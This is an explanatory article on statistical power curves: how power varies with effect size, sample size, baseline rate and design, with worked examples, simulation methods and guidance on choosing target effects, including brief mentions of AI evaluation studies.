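# Statistical power as a function of effect size, in trials and in AI evaluations

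## Why power is a curve and not a single number

Statistical power is the probability that a planned test gives a significant result if the true effect has a stated size. Researchers mostly calculate it before a study begins, to decide how large a sample they need, and funders and ethics boards often ask to see it. The calculation applies to any experiment that ends in a significance test, including experiments that measure whether access to an AI system makes people better at a task. Protocols and papers usually report power as one number, such as "the study has 80% power", but that number is incomplete without an effect size, because a study has a different power for every size the true effect might have.

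### The vocabulary of a test

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 64 people to a training course and 64 to no course, then gives everyone the same exam. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. She wants to know whether the course raises the average score.

The null hypothesis is that the course makes no difference. Even if that is true, the two averages will differ somewhat because of chance in who ended up in which group. The standard error measures this chance variation as the typical distance between the observed difference and the true difference if the study were repeated many times. Here it is about 2.65 points, and it would be smaller if the groups were larger.

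A significance test is a rule that she fixes before seeing the data. She uses the usual two-sided rule, which calls the result significant if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors (here about 5.2 points) from zero in either direction. If the null hypothesis is true, chance alone will produce a difference that large in 5% of repetitions. A significant result when there is no effect is a false positive, or Type I error, and the highest probability of one that the test allows, here 5%, is called alpha. A false negative, or Type II error, occurs when the course works but the result is not significant. The probability of a false negative is called beta, and power is one minus beta.

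A 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (5.2 points in this study). Intervals built this way contain the true difference in 95% of repetitions, and the test is significant exactly when the interval excludes zero.

Effect size is how large the difference between two conditions is, on a stated scale such as exam points. The standardised difference, d, is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation is 15 points, a course that adds 7.5 points has an effect of d = 0.5. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) labels d = 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen meant a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye, and he acknowledges that he set the values subjectively.

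When the outcome is success or failure, the same effect can be expressed on several scales. If 20% of the control group succeed (the baseline rate) and 30% of the treated group do, the risk difference is 10 percentage points, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is about 1.7. A power statement is therefore hard to use if it omits the scale.

Power depends on the true difference, not the difference a study happens to observe, and nobody knows the true difference when planning the study.

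### One design, many powers

Alpha can be a single number because the null hypothesis sets the effect at a single value, zero. The alternative hypothesis, that the course has some effect, includes both a half-point gain and a fifteen-point gain, and a study of 128 people is far more likely to detect the larger one.

A test's power depends on the size of the true effect. *Effect Size, Sample Size and Power*, a section of Danielle Navarro's statistics textbook on LibreTexts, illustrates this with an experiment on extrasensory perception. A hundred people guess at a hidden card, and the null hypothesis is that they are right half the time. The test's cut-offs depend only on that hypothesis, so they don't change with the true rate. If the true rate is 55%, the likely results shift a little towards the upper cut-off and some cross it, whereas if it is 70%, almost all of them do. Both rates fall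 under the alternative hypothesis but give quite different false negative rates, so the researcher has no single false negative rate, or beta, to report. A power function instead gives the probability of a significant result for each possible true value. The power curve plots that probability against the true effect, with the design, sample size and test held fixed.

The figures below give the power curve for the training course study (two groups of 64, two-sided 5% test). They are based on a normal distribution with a known standard error for the observed difference, which is a very close approximation at this sample size.

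| True effect (d) | In exam points | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% (alpha) |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 81% |
| 0.6 | 9 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 99% |

At zero effect, the curve equals alpha. Any significant result there is a false positive, so "power" is not strictly the right word. As the effect grows, the curve rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens as it approaches 100%. Because the test is two-sided, the curve for a course that lowered scores would be the mirror image.

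The steep part of the curve deserves the most attention because many plausible effects lie there. Between d = 0.3 and d = 0.5, a difference of three exam points, the course study's power rises from about 40% to 80%. The textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need* explains that with 40% power, if the effect is real and someone runs the study ten times, only about four runs give a significant difference. If ten teams ran the course study correctly and the true effect were d = 0.3, about six would fail to detect it.

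Jerzy Neyman, one of the two statisticians who built the theory, laid out a similar table for agricultural researchers in Lucknow in January 1957. His case was a treatment that either succeeds or fails on each trial, with the null hypothesis that it succeeds no more than half the time. With 40 trials and a test at roughly the 5% level, the researcher declares the treatment beneficial after 26 or more successes. Neyman (1957), in *The Use of the Concept of Power in Agricultural Experimentation*, gives the probability of reaching that mark as 4.0% if the true success rate is one half, 31.7% if it is 0.6 and 80.7% if it is 0.7. (The first figure is 4.0% rather than 5% because successes come in whole numbers and no cut-off hits 5% exactly.)

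Neyman then used the table to criticize advice that he said was common: use the stricter 1% level and don't be afraid of small samples, since 15 trials can reach significance even with three failures. The power of that experiment is 9.0% at a true success rate of 0.6 and 29.7% at 0.7. Neyman called the advice thoughtless, but he allowed that a researcher who cares only about treatments that succeed 99% of the time might find 15 trials perfectly satisfactory. Whether the design is adequate depends on which point on its power curve matters to the researcher.

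### What "80% power" leaves out

The course study has 80% power to detect an effect of d = 0.5, but only 40% or 20% power to detect smaller effects. Someone who says only that the study has 80% power leaves out the effect size they assumed. A listener who believes that such courses typically achieve d = 0.2 then can't tell that the study will probably fail to detect an effect of that size.

A claim of 80% power can describe very different studies if it omits the effect size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, Cohen's sample size tables list 26 people per group for 80% power against a large effect, 64 for a medium one and 393 for a small one. Three research teams could therefore run studies of 52, 128 and 786 people and all state in their protocols that they have 80% power. If the true effect is d = 0.5 in all three, the first study has power of about 44%, the second 81% and the third nearly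 100%.

Power drops just as sharply within one study when the planner has overestimated the effect. If a two-sided 5% test has 80% power at the hoped-for effect but the true effect is half as large, its power is about 29% under the same normal approximation, regardless of subject matter or sample size. A careful planner therefore states the assumed effect along with the power. Senn (2025), in *Relevant significance*, for example, plans an imaginary clinical trial with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power if the true difference between treatments is 1, so the reader can ask why he chose 1.

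That question is often hard to answer. Navarro writes that she remains a little suspicious of power analysis because she has rarely had a good enough idea of the likely effect to interpret the result. She adds that the only people who ask her wife, a statistical consultant, for a power analysis are writing grant applications. I think this is a fair complaint about how power analysis is used in practice.

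Uncertainty about the true effect size is a bigger problem for a single power figure than for a power curve. To calculate a single figure, the researcher has to know the effect size or pretend to. With a curve, she needs only a range of effect sizes, and she can see how much power the study would lose if the true effect is at the low end.

*This came up in class today and I wanted to repost it* (2026), a blog post, takes a harsher view. In its worked example, a study of 784 people still falls short, and the post concludes that 80% power is not so easy to achieve. It also denies that statistical significance should be the goal of an experiment, but it would still require a researcher to give a serious hypothesised effect size and estimate the standard error of the proposed study. The power calculation for the course study uses only those two quantities and alpha. Even a reader with no interest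 in significance can use the two quantities to judge whether the noise in a study will swamp the effect.

### The same curve read from the other axis

A power curve can also be read in reverse, from a chosen power to an effect size. Any three of power, effect size, sample size and alpha determine the fourth, as a UCLA seminar on power analysis explains. With 64 per group, an alpha of 5% and power of 80%, the effect size is d = 0.50, or about 7.4 exam points. This is the minimum detectable effect, the effect at which the power curve reaches a chosen level, usually 80%. For the same study, choosing 90% power raises the minimum detectable effect to d = 0.57.

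Despite the name, a study can detect effects smaller than its minimum detectable effect. That minimum is d = 0.50 for the course study, which still has a 40% chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.3. An observed difference is significant once it reaches 1.96 standard errors, or d = 0.35 in this study, so it doesn't have to reach 0.50. If the true effect is exactly 0.35, the study has an even chance of detecting it. If the true effect equals the minimum detectable effect, the study misses it one time in five.

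The minimum detectable effect follows from the study's design, so it doesn't show whether an effect of that size is worth finding. The smallest effect of interest is the smallest true effect that would matter to the decision the study serves, and it has to come from outside the statistics. If a three-point gain would be enough for a school to pay for the course, the smallest effect of interest is d = 0.2, and a study with a minimum detectable effect of 0.50 is too small for the school's purpose. Neyman similarly observed that a success rate of 0.500001 is better than one half, but so slightly that the difference is not worth thinking about, and that where an important advantage begins is a practical and subjective question.

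### Neyman, Pearson and Cohen

The power curve came from a change in what statisticians expected a test to do. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) describes the older method as calculating how probable some feature of the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and counting a very small probability against the hypothesis. That calculation uses no alternative hypothesis. Neyman and Pearson doubted that any test of this kind could, by itself, give valuable evidence about a particular hypothesis. They proposed looking instead for rules of behaviour that people could follow without being wrong too often in the long run.

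A test can reject a true hypothesis or fail to reject a false one. Neyman and Pearson compared this problem to Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict, which raises the question of whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one. They fixed the chance of the first kind of error and then, among all the tests with that chance, picked the one most likely to reject the hypothesis when a given alternative is true. To do this, they had to calculate the chance of rejection separately for each alternative. The function that gives this chance for each alternative is now called the power function.

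One of their examples gives two points on such a curve. A researcher has five observations from a population with a known mean and tests, at the 1% level, whether its standard deviation equals a stated value. If the true standard deviation is double the stated one, a test using the sample variance misses the difference 49% of the time. If it is triple, the test misses it 17% of the time. A better test, which uses the known mean, lowers the 49% to 42%. They wrote that the investigator must decide how to balance the two kinds of error.

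Thirty years later, Cohen found that investigators were not striking a balance between the two types of error. He surveyed the 1960 volume of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology* and calculated a mean power of 0.48 against medium effects, a little under an even chance of detecting one. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer did the same for a 1984 volume of its successor and found that power had not materially improved. Of the 54 articles they reviewed, two mentioned power and none estimated it.

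In his handbook, *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (1988), Cohen proposed that investigators with no other basis for choosing should aim for power of 0.80. *Cohen's Convention* (Arslan and Zenker, 2024) quotes the passage at length. Cohen called the value "arbitrary but reasonable". His chief reason was that researchers already accepted a 5% risk of a false positive, and he considered false positives generally about four times as serious as false negatives, so a 20% risk of a false negative was tolerable. In *A Power Primer* he adds a practical reason. Much lower power would leave too great a risk of missing the effect, and much higher power would require more subjects than most investigators have the resources to study.

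The four-to-one argument holds only at the assumed effect size. Alpha stays at 5% whatever the course's true effect, but the probability of a false negative changes with that effect. In the course study, it is about 20%, four times alpha, if d = 0.5. If d = 0.3, it is 60%, twelve times alpha, and if d = 0.8, it is about 0.5%, a tenth of alpha. So a researcher who adopts the convention because she agrees with Cohen about the relative seriousness of the errors gets the ratio she wanted only if she guessed the effect correctly. Cohen offered 80% for investigators who had no better basis for choosing a power level, and he was explicit that the resulting sample size depends on the effect size they assume.

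## How to compute and draw a power curve

For a large study with a simple design, each point on a power curve takes one line of arithmetic. The planner needs the standard error of the estimated effect and the test's critical value, which is its cut-off in standard errors (1.96 for a two-sided 5% test). She picks a true effect, calculates how often the observed effect would fall beyond the critical value, and repeats this for other effects.

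### The general formula

Suppose that the training course really adds 6 points. If the researcher repeated her study many times, the observed differences would follow a normal distribution centred on 6. The standard error is about 2.65 points, so the centre lies 6 / 2.65 = 2.26 standard errors above zero, which is 0.30 above the critical value. In a normal distribution, 62% of values lie above a point 0.30 standard deviations below the centre. The power at 6 points is therefore 62%. In general:

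Power ≈ Φ(effect / standard error − critical value)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. Any spreadsheet can calculate it.

The formula counts only significant results in the direction of the true effect. A two-sided test can also give a significant result in the wrong direction, with probability Φ(−effect / standard error − critical value). This probability matters only when the true effect is near zero. At zero effect, a significant result has a 2.5% probability in each direction, which adds up to the alpha of 5%. If the course adds 1.5 points, the probability of a significant result in the wrong direction is 0.6%, and if it adds 6 points, the probability is almost zero.

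The argument applies to any roughly normal estimate, such as a difference in means, a difference in proportions or a regression coefficient. It treats the standard error as known, although the researcher has to estimate it from her data. *Stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials* uses the same reasoning and considers this assumption fully justifiable if the trial is large.

For two means, with n people in each group and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is σ√(2/n). Dividing the effect by σ gives d, so the formula becomes:

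Power ≈ Φ(d√(n/2) − critical value)

Solving for n gives the usual sample size formula. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, n per group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², which is 63 at d = 0.5. An exact calculation, which accounts for the standard deviation being estimated from the data, gives 64. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* reports both figures and recommends the exact method for groups smaller than about 30.

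Because the effect enters the formula only as a multiple of the standard error, all two-sided 5% tests of means have the same power curve when the horizontal axis shows the effect in standard errors. Power is 50% at 1.96 standard errors, 80% at 2.80 and 90% at 3.24. A planner who knows the standard error can sketch the curve from those three points.

### What each input does to the curve

The table changes one input of the course study at a time.

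| Design | Power at no effect | Power at 4.5 points | Power at 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 64 per group, SD 15, two-sided 5% | 5% | 40% | 81% |
| 128 per group | 5% | 67% | 98% |
| 256 per group | 5% | 92% | over 99% |
| SD of 20 instead of 15 | 5% | 25% | 56% |
| Two-sided 1% test | 1% | 19% | 60% |
| One-sided 5% test | 5% | 52% | 88% |

A larger sample squeezes the curve horizontally towards zero effect without changing its height there. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many people. A larger standard deviation stretches the curve outwards. The planner has to guess the standard deviation, and if she guesses 15 and it turns out to be 20, the trial has 56% power to detect a gain of 7.5 points instead of the 81% she calculated.

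A stricter alpha lowers the whole curve, including its starting height. Moving from 5% to 1% reduces the course study's power by 21 percentage points at effects of both 4.5 and 7.5 points, but barely changes it where the original power was close to 100%.

A one-sided 5% test puts all of its alpha in one direction, so its critical value is 1.645. For a course that raises scores, it has the same power as a two-sided 10% test. But it cannot detect harm. If the course lowered scores by 4.5 points, a two-sided 5% test would detect the drop 40% of the time. A one-sided test therefore makes sense only if the researcher would treat a harmful course the same as a useless one.

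### Proportions need a baseline and a scale

When the outcome is success or failure, the spread of the data depends on the success rates themselves. With true rates of p₁ in the control group and p₂ in the treated group, the standard error of the risk difference is:

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Suppose a study has 100 people per group, uses a two-sided 5% test and is designed to detect a risk ratio of 2. If the baseline rate is 20%, the treated rate is 40%. The difference of 20 percentage points is 3.16 times its standard error of 6.3 points, so the power is Φ(3.16 − 1.96), or about 89%. If the baseline rate is 5%, the treated rate is 10%. The difference of 5 points is only 1.35 times its standard error of 3.7 points, so the power is about 27%. Power falls because the lower baseline reduces the difference much more than it reduces the standard error.

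Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give a slightly more careful formula. If there is no effect, both groups have the same success rate, so the cut-off for significance should use the average rate p̄:

Power = Φ([|p₂ − p₁|√n − z√(2p̄(1 − p̄))] / √[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)])

where z is the critical value. This gives 88% and 27% for the two baselines. For sample sizes, Walter and Belo add a continuity correction, which allows for successes coming in whole numbers. Applied to power, it amounts to subtracting 1/n from the difference in rates, and it lowers the two figures to 84% and 19%. The corrected figures are a better guide if the researcher plans a cautious test such as Fisher's exact test, which calculates its p-value from the possible tables of counts instead of from a normal curve.

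The effect scale matters as much as the baseline. At a 20% baseline, a risk ratio of 2, an odds ratio of 2.67 and a risk difference of 20 points all mean the same rise, to 40%, so they have the same power. At any other baseline they give different treated rates, shown here in brackets for 100 people per group.

| Baseline rate | Risk ratio 2 | Odds ratio 2.67 | Risk difference 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
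| 5% | 27% (10%) | 46% (12%) | 98% (25%) |
| 10% | 52% (20%) | 70% (23%) | 95% (30%) |
| 20% | 89% (40%) | 89% (40%) | 89% (40%) |
| 40% | over 99% (80%) | 94% (64%) | 82% (60%) |

Power rises steeply with the baseline rate when the risk ratio is fixed, but when the risk difference is fixed, it falls as the two rates approach 50%, where binary outcomes vary most. *Sample Size & Power*, an online statistics handbook, gives roughly 200 people per group to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, but 388 for a rise from 50% to 60%.

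So the scale of the effect, relative or absolute, determines whether a low or a high baseline is the cautious assumption. *Metformin in women with type 2 diabetes in pregnancy (MiTy)* describes a trial that expected the drug to cut a composite of bad outcomes by a quarter in relative terms. The usual rate in a database was 62%, but the planners assumed 50% to be conservative. With 246 women per group, they had 80% power at the 50% rate and over 90% at 62%. *A pragmatic randomized controlled trial of multi-dose oral ondansetron for pediatric gastroenteritis* describes a trial that aimed for an absolute reduction of 10 points, from 30% to 20%, and needed 784 children for 90% power. A higher baseline would lower this trial's power. If the true rates were 40% and 30%, the general formula gives about 84%.

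A power statement about proportions should give both group rates. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, which covers randomised trials, recommends reporting both rates along with the absolute or relative effect. For means, it recommends reporting the difference in its original units, the standard deviation and the standardised difference.

### One curve for each plausible baseline

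*StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026), a language for writing study protocols as programs, defines power at a "planning point" that includes the effect and any other quantity the calculation needs, such as the baseline rate or the variance. If a planner fixes the baseline and varies only the effect, the resulting curve will not show the uncertainty about the baseline.

Uncertainty about the control-group rate is considerable even in well-funded medical research. Olivier, Struß and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials*, compared planned and observed control-group rates in 321 trials from three leading medical journals. The median planned rate was 11.0% and the median observed rate was 9.0%; the planned rate was too high in 61% of the trials. The trials had a median of about 2,200 participants, and most cited some earlier evidence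 for the assumed rate. A small study of a new task will usually have less evidence on which to base its assumption.

*CORONIS*, a trial of caesarean section techniques, planned for 80% power to detect a relative risk of 0.85, assuming an event rate of 15% in the control group. The observed overall rate was about 9%. If the control rate was also 9%, the original sample would have had about 57% power to detect the same relative risk, allowing for the planners' assumed 15% loss to follow-up. The planners responded by raising the total from about 15,000 women to 15,492, which adds only one or two percentage points of power by the same calculation.

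The remedy is to draw a family of curves, one for each plausible baseline, on the same axes. This is the family for 100 people per group and a two-sided 5% test:

| True risk ratio | 5% baseline | 10% baseline | 20% baseline | 30% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 19% | 38% | 60% |
| 2 | 27% | 52% | 89% | 99% |
| 3 | 67% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 4 | 91% | over 99% | over 99% | impossible |

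Each column is one power curve. At 80% power, the minimum detectable risk ratio is about 1.9 with a 20% baseline, 2.5 with 10% and 3.4 with 5%. A planner who believes the baseline is between 5% and 20% therefore doesn't know whether her study can detect a doubling. Comparing the curves lets her see this before she spends any money. Low baselines are a particular problem when the task is hard for everyone, as it was in the 2025 wet-lab trial of AI help for novices. In the last row, a risk ratio of 4 is impossible with a 30% baseline because the treated rate would have to be 120%.

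For continuous outcomes, the equivalent is to draw one curve for each plausible standard deviation, with the effect in its original units. Plotting against d hides the uncertainty about the standard deviation, because converting an effect to d requires assuming a value for it.

Readers should check the axes of any published curve, because some show power against sample size rather than effect size. LibreTexts' *Power Curves*, a short recipe in R, calculates power for three effect sizes at sample sizes from 10 to 500 in steps of 10, then plots power against sample size with one line per effect. That layout is convenient for choosing a sample size, but it doesn't show power for effects between d = 0.2 and d = 0.5.

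### Estimating power by simulation

When no formula fits the planned analysis, the planner can have a computer run the study many times on invented data. The method follows directly from the definition of power:

1. Choose a true effect, and fix everything else that shapes the data, such as the baseline rate, the standard deviation and the expected dropout.
2. Generate data for one complete study of the planned size.
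3. Run the planned analysis on those data and record whether the result is significant.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times. The proportion of significant results is the estimated power at that effect.
5. Move to the next effect on a grid and repeat, then plot the proportions.

*Introduction to Power Analysis*, from the manual for the Superpower simulation package, simulates 5,000 studies of two groups with a true effect of d = 0.5 and analyses each with a t-test. With 20 people per group, 1,728 of the studies are significant, a power of 35%. With 50 per group the power is 70%, and with 80 it is 88.7%, close to the 88.2% given by the exact formula.

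The half-point gap comes from the limited number of runs. An estimated power is itself a proportion, so it has a standard error, which statisticians call the Monte Carlo error:

√[power × (1 − power) / number of runs]

When power is estimated by simulation, the Monte Carlo standard error at 80% power is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 runs and 0.4 with 10,000. The error is largest at 50% power, where *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* calculates that 10,000 runs keep it to half a percentage point. The paper's review of 100 simulation studies in one volume of a statistics journal found that 93 didn't mention Monte Carlo error and only four justified their number of runs.

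For a power curve, 1,000 runs per point are enough to show the shape but too few to decide whether a design meets a target. StatClaim treats a design as having met a target of 80% only if the whole 95% interval around the simulated power is at or above 80%. With 1,000 runs, the lowest estimate that passes is between 82% and 83%. More runs take only computer time, so it makes sense to add them when an estimate is borderline.

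The first point on the grid should be an effect of zero, where the right answer is already known. A two-sided 5% test should be significant in about 5% of 10,000 or so runs. Arnold, Hogan and colleagues (2011) recommend this check on the program in *Simulation methods to estimate design power*. If the figure is 9%, either the code has a mistake or the planned test gives too many false positives, and the rest of the curve will overstate power. They also advise setting the random number seed so that anyone who reruns the program gets the same answer.

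Adding more runs reduces only the Monte Carlo error. If the planner assumed the wrong baseline, 100,000 runs will give a precise estimate of power, but it may be wrong for the actual study. The R package pwr computes power for standard tests, and *SimEngine* (2024) is an R framework for building custom simulations and reporting their Monte Carlo error.

### When the simple formula is not enough

The formula assumes independent observations and an estimate that is close to normal. Small counts, exact tests, clustering and repeated measurements each break one of those assumptions.

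When there are few successes, a test can produce only a few different p-values. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* simulated 10,000 comparisons of two groups of ten with a success-or-failure outcome and obtained only a handful. With so few possible p-values, a test with a 5% alpha rarely has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. Fisher's exact test keeps the rate at or below 5% by being conservative, which lowers its power. Detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 40% with 80% power takes 32 people per group by Walter and Belo's uncorrected formula, and 36 by Manathunga's exact calculation for Fisher's test.

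To calculate power exactly, without random numbers, the computer lists every possible pair of success counts, marks the pairs that would be significant under the test, and adds up their probabilities under the assumed rates. Adding one person per group can slightly lower the power calculated this way, because it can raise the number of successes needed for significance. Manathunga's search therefore checks every smaller sample size separately before returning 36 as the minimum.

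Clustering arises when a study assigns whole groups, such as villages or classrooms, to a treatment. People in the same group tend to resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information than an independent one would. The usual correction is the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in each cluster, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent people.

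Arnold and colleagues estimated ρ = 0.12 from the heights of 2,090 young children in 160 Indonesian villages. With 20 children per village, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.12 = 3.28, so a trial with 20 villages and 400 children per arm has the same power as one with 122 independent children per arm. If the true effect is d = 0.2, a planner who ignored the clustering would calculate 81% power, but the actual power is about 35%. Reaching 80% would take around 65 villages per arm. Measuring more children in the same villages would hardly help, because with ρ = 0.12 a village can never provide more information than about eight independent children (1/ρ). Benchmark questions that share a source text cluster in the same way.

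If the clusters are numerous and similar in size, correcting the formula by the design effect is enough. Arnold and colleagues simulated designs with 20 to 200 villages per arm and found very good agreement with the formula. No formula covers their other example, a planned trial in Bangladesh. Researchers would assign sanitation campaigns to villages and food supplements to households within them, and would measure each child's height twice, two years apart. Heights are correlated within villages and within children. They simulated the trial by drawing a random value for each village, each child and each measurement, removing 10% of the children as dropouts, and running the planned regression on the rest. This produced separate power curves for the two treatments and their interaction, and power was much lower for the interaction.

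Measuring the same person several times can increase power, because it can cancel out some of the differences between people. According to *Sample size calculation for a stepped wedge trial*, formulas for one-off measurements are likely to overestimate the sample needed for this design, in which groups switch to the treatment one after another.

### Common faults

**The curve may be for a different analysis from the one planned.** When the planned analysis has no ready formula, some statisticians calculate the sample size for a simpler analysis and others simulate (Huang, 2013, *Simplification or simulation*). The simpler analysis may be a reasonable substitute, but calculating power for a different type of outcome is a more serious mismatch. *Universal cannabis outcomes from the Climate and Preventure (CAP) study* reports on a school-based trial that aimed for 480 pupils per group to detect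 d = 0.3 on continuous outcomes such as knowledge. Cannabis use is a yes-or-no outcome, and the original calculation didn't account for how common it was. The researchers later used an odds ratio of 0.7 as the expected effect on cannabis use. Even ignoring clustering by school, 480 pupils per group would give about 68% power to detect that effect if 30% of the control group use cannabis, and 34% if 10% do.

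**The normal approximation can overstate power when the expected number of successes is small.** Suppose a trial has 100 people per group, with success rates of 1% in the control group and 4% in the treated group. The general formula gives 28% power, but the expected counts are only one success and four. If no one in the control group succeeds, the treated group needs at least six successes for a significant result on Fisher's exact test. If one person does, it needs at least eight. Adding up the probabilities of all the significant results gives a power of about 10%. A planner should therefore multiply each success rate by the group size and use an exact calculation or a simulation if either answer is below about five. The same check applies to failures when nearly everyone succeeds.

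**The curve doesn't account for attrition or non-adherence.** People who leave a study reduce its sample size, while people who don't follow their assigned treatment reduce the effect itself, which raises the required sample more. The planners of the ondansetron trial allowed for both. They divided the required 784 children by 0.9 to cover a 10% loss to follow-up, which gave about 870. They also expected 5% of children to stop the treatment and 3% to get it outside the study, which together would shrink the difference between the groups to 92%. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, they divided again by 0.92², giving 1,030. If they had randomised only 784, power would have been about 81% instead of the planned 90%.

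This adjustment assumes that people drop out at random. Arnold and colleagues caution that investigators can't use formulas or simulations to work out how best to design a study that loses people for reasons connected to the outcome. If the weakest students leave the course group before the exam, the observed difference will be too large, no matter how many people the researcher recruits.

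## Choosing the range of effects and the sample size

A power curve can cover any range of effects, but only part of that range helps a planner decide whether her study is worth running. To find that part, she needs the smallest effect of interest, the effect she expects, and the range of effects that existing evidence leaves plausible. These can differ enough that choosing one over another changes the sample size sixfold.

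Suppose a gain of 3 points (d = 0.2) would persuade the school to pay for the training course, the researcher expects a gain of 7.5 points (d = 0.5), and similar courses have produced gains of zero to 12 points (d = 0.8). Her horizontal axis should run from zero to at least 12 points, with vertical lines at 3 and 7.5. If the course could plausibly confuse students and lower their scores, the axis should also extend below zero.

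### The smallest effect that would matter

In *Sample Size Justification*, a chapter of his statistics textbook, Lakens calls an explicit smallest effect of interest the strongest possible basis for a sample size. A researcher who bases her sample size on the effect she expects can't be sure of her study's power, because the true effect is unknown. But if the study has 80% power at 3 points, it has at least 80% power at every larger gain. She can then tell the school that, if her other assumptions hold, the study has at most a 20% chance of missing a gain worth paying for.

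The smallest effect worth detecting has to come from the decision the study will inform. If the course costs $60 per student and the school could buy extra exam points through tutoring at $20 each, the course must add at least 3 points to be as good a purchase. Few people know offhand what a 5-point change means on a scale such as a pain score. Researchers can anchor the scale to something more familiar, for example by comparing the score changes of patients who say they have improved with those of patients who say they haven't. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* favours this method, along with asking patients and professionals directly. It also warns that a difference that matters to one person may not be the right target for a trial, which compares group averages.

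Cohen's labels are a poor substitute for deciding which effect size matters. A planner who enters d = 0.5 because it is "medium" hasn't addressed whether a difference of 7.5 exam points matters to anyone. Lakens says he sees the "medium" effect most often in power analyses of two groups because G*Power, a popular program, offers it as the default. He advises against using the labels for power analysis at all, and DELTA2 treats a standardised effect on its own as a last resort.

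People will still disagree about the value. One researcher may dismiss anything below d = 0.3 while another cares about d = 0.1. If the study serves a particular decision, the person who will make that decision should choose the value. If it serves several decisions, the planner can mark several values on the axis.

The drawback is that the course study needs about 393 people per group for 80% power at 3 points, compared with 64 at 7.5 points. If the true gain is 7.5 points, most of the larger sample is unnecessary. A sequential design reduces this waste by letting the researcher stop early if the result is already clear. The researcher analyses the data at planned points, using stricter cut-offs to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Lakens recommends such designs when the effect is very uncertain or may well exceed the smallest effect of interest.

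The planner should also consider what she can conclude if the course does nothing. An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter, by rejecting effects as large as the smallest effect of interest. A non-significant result doesn't show this. In Lakens's example, a study needs 133 people per group for 90% power to detect d = 0.4, and 136 per group for 90% power to reject effects that large if the true effect is zero. If the true effect is d = 0.1 instead, the power of the equivalence test falls to about 79%.

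### The effect the planner expects

Planning a study around the expected effect makes sense when the study tests that expectation. If a theory predicts a gain of 7.5 points, a study with high power at 7.5 points can provide evidence against the theory if it finds no significant effect. The same study would be a poor guide to whether the school should buy the course, because it has only 20% power to detect a 3-point gain.

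The expected effect can also be smaller than the smallest effect of interest. If the researcher expects a 1.5-point gain and the school needs 3, a study large enough to detect 1.5 points would probably produce a significant result, but the school would still have no reason to buy the course. She would do better to test whether she can rule out a gain of 3 points, or spend the money improving the course.

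Expecting a larger effect allows a smaller and cheaper study, so planners are tempted to be optimistic. According to DELTA2, many target differences in published trials appear to have been chosen for convenience or to fit the research budget. A planner can guard against this by writing down her expected effect, and her reasons for it, before calculating any sample size.

### Why pilot studies and published effects mislead

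Previous results are the obvious basis for an expected effect size, but they tend to exaggerate the true effect. Suppose the true effect of the course is d = 0.3 and many researchers run the study with 64 people per group. An observed effect has to reach d = 0.35 to be significant, so every significant result overstates the true effect, and the significant results average about d = 0.47. If journals publish only those, a researcher who plans a new study from the literature will recruit about 71 people per group, expecting 80% power, but her actual power will be about 43%. She would need about 175 people per group to have 80% power.

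In an example from Lakens, a published study with three groups of 15 reports an effect that explains 17.6% of the variance in the outcome. The next study would need 17 people per group if that estimate is taken at face value, but 73 if it is corrected with a method that assumes journals publish only significant results.

Lakens advises that before using a meta-analysis, researchers should check that its studies resemble the planned one, that their effects are reasonably consistent, and that tests for publication bias find no serious problem. If the effects vary, he suggests using the subset of studies most similar to the planned one.

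A researcher's own pilot study avoids publication bias, but its estimate is noisy. With 20 people per group, the standard error of d is about 0.32, so if the true effect is 0.3, a pilot could easily suggest a large effect or a harmful one. Using the pilot to decide whether to go ahead also introduces selection bias. Suppose the researcher can afford at most 64 people per group and goes ahead only if the pilot shows at least d = 0.5, because a smaller effect would call for a larger study. If the true effect is again 0.3, about a quarter of pilots will pass by luck, and the studies that follow will have at most 40% power.

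DELTA2 describes pilot trials as typically too small to show what difference is realistic, but recommends using them to estimate the other inputs, such as the standard deviation or the control group's success rate. These estimates are also uncertain. For example, if 6 of 30 people in a pilot's control group succeed, the estimated baseline is 20% with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the planner still needs power curves for a range of baselines.

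One cautious response is to plan for an effect at the low end of the estimate's confidence interval. *Sample Size Justification* describes a version called safeguard power, which uses the lower limit of a 60% interval. For an observed effect of d = 0.5 from 64 people per group, that limit is about 0.35, which doubles the required sample to about 128 per group. Lakens notes that this makes a power analysis more conservative but not necessarily more accurate. Safeguard power corrects for publication bias only by accident.

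### What the guidance asks for

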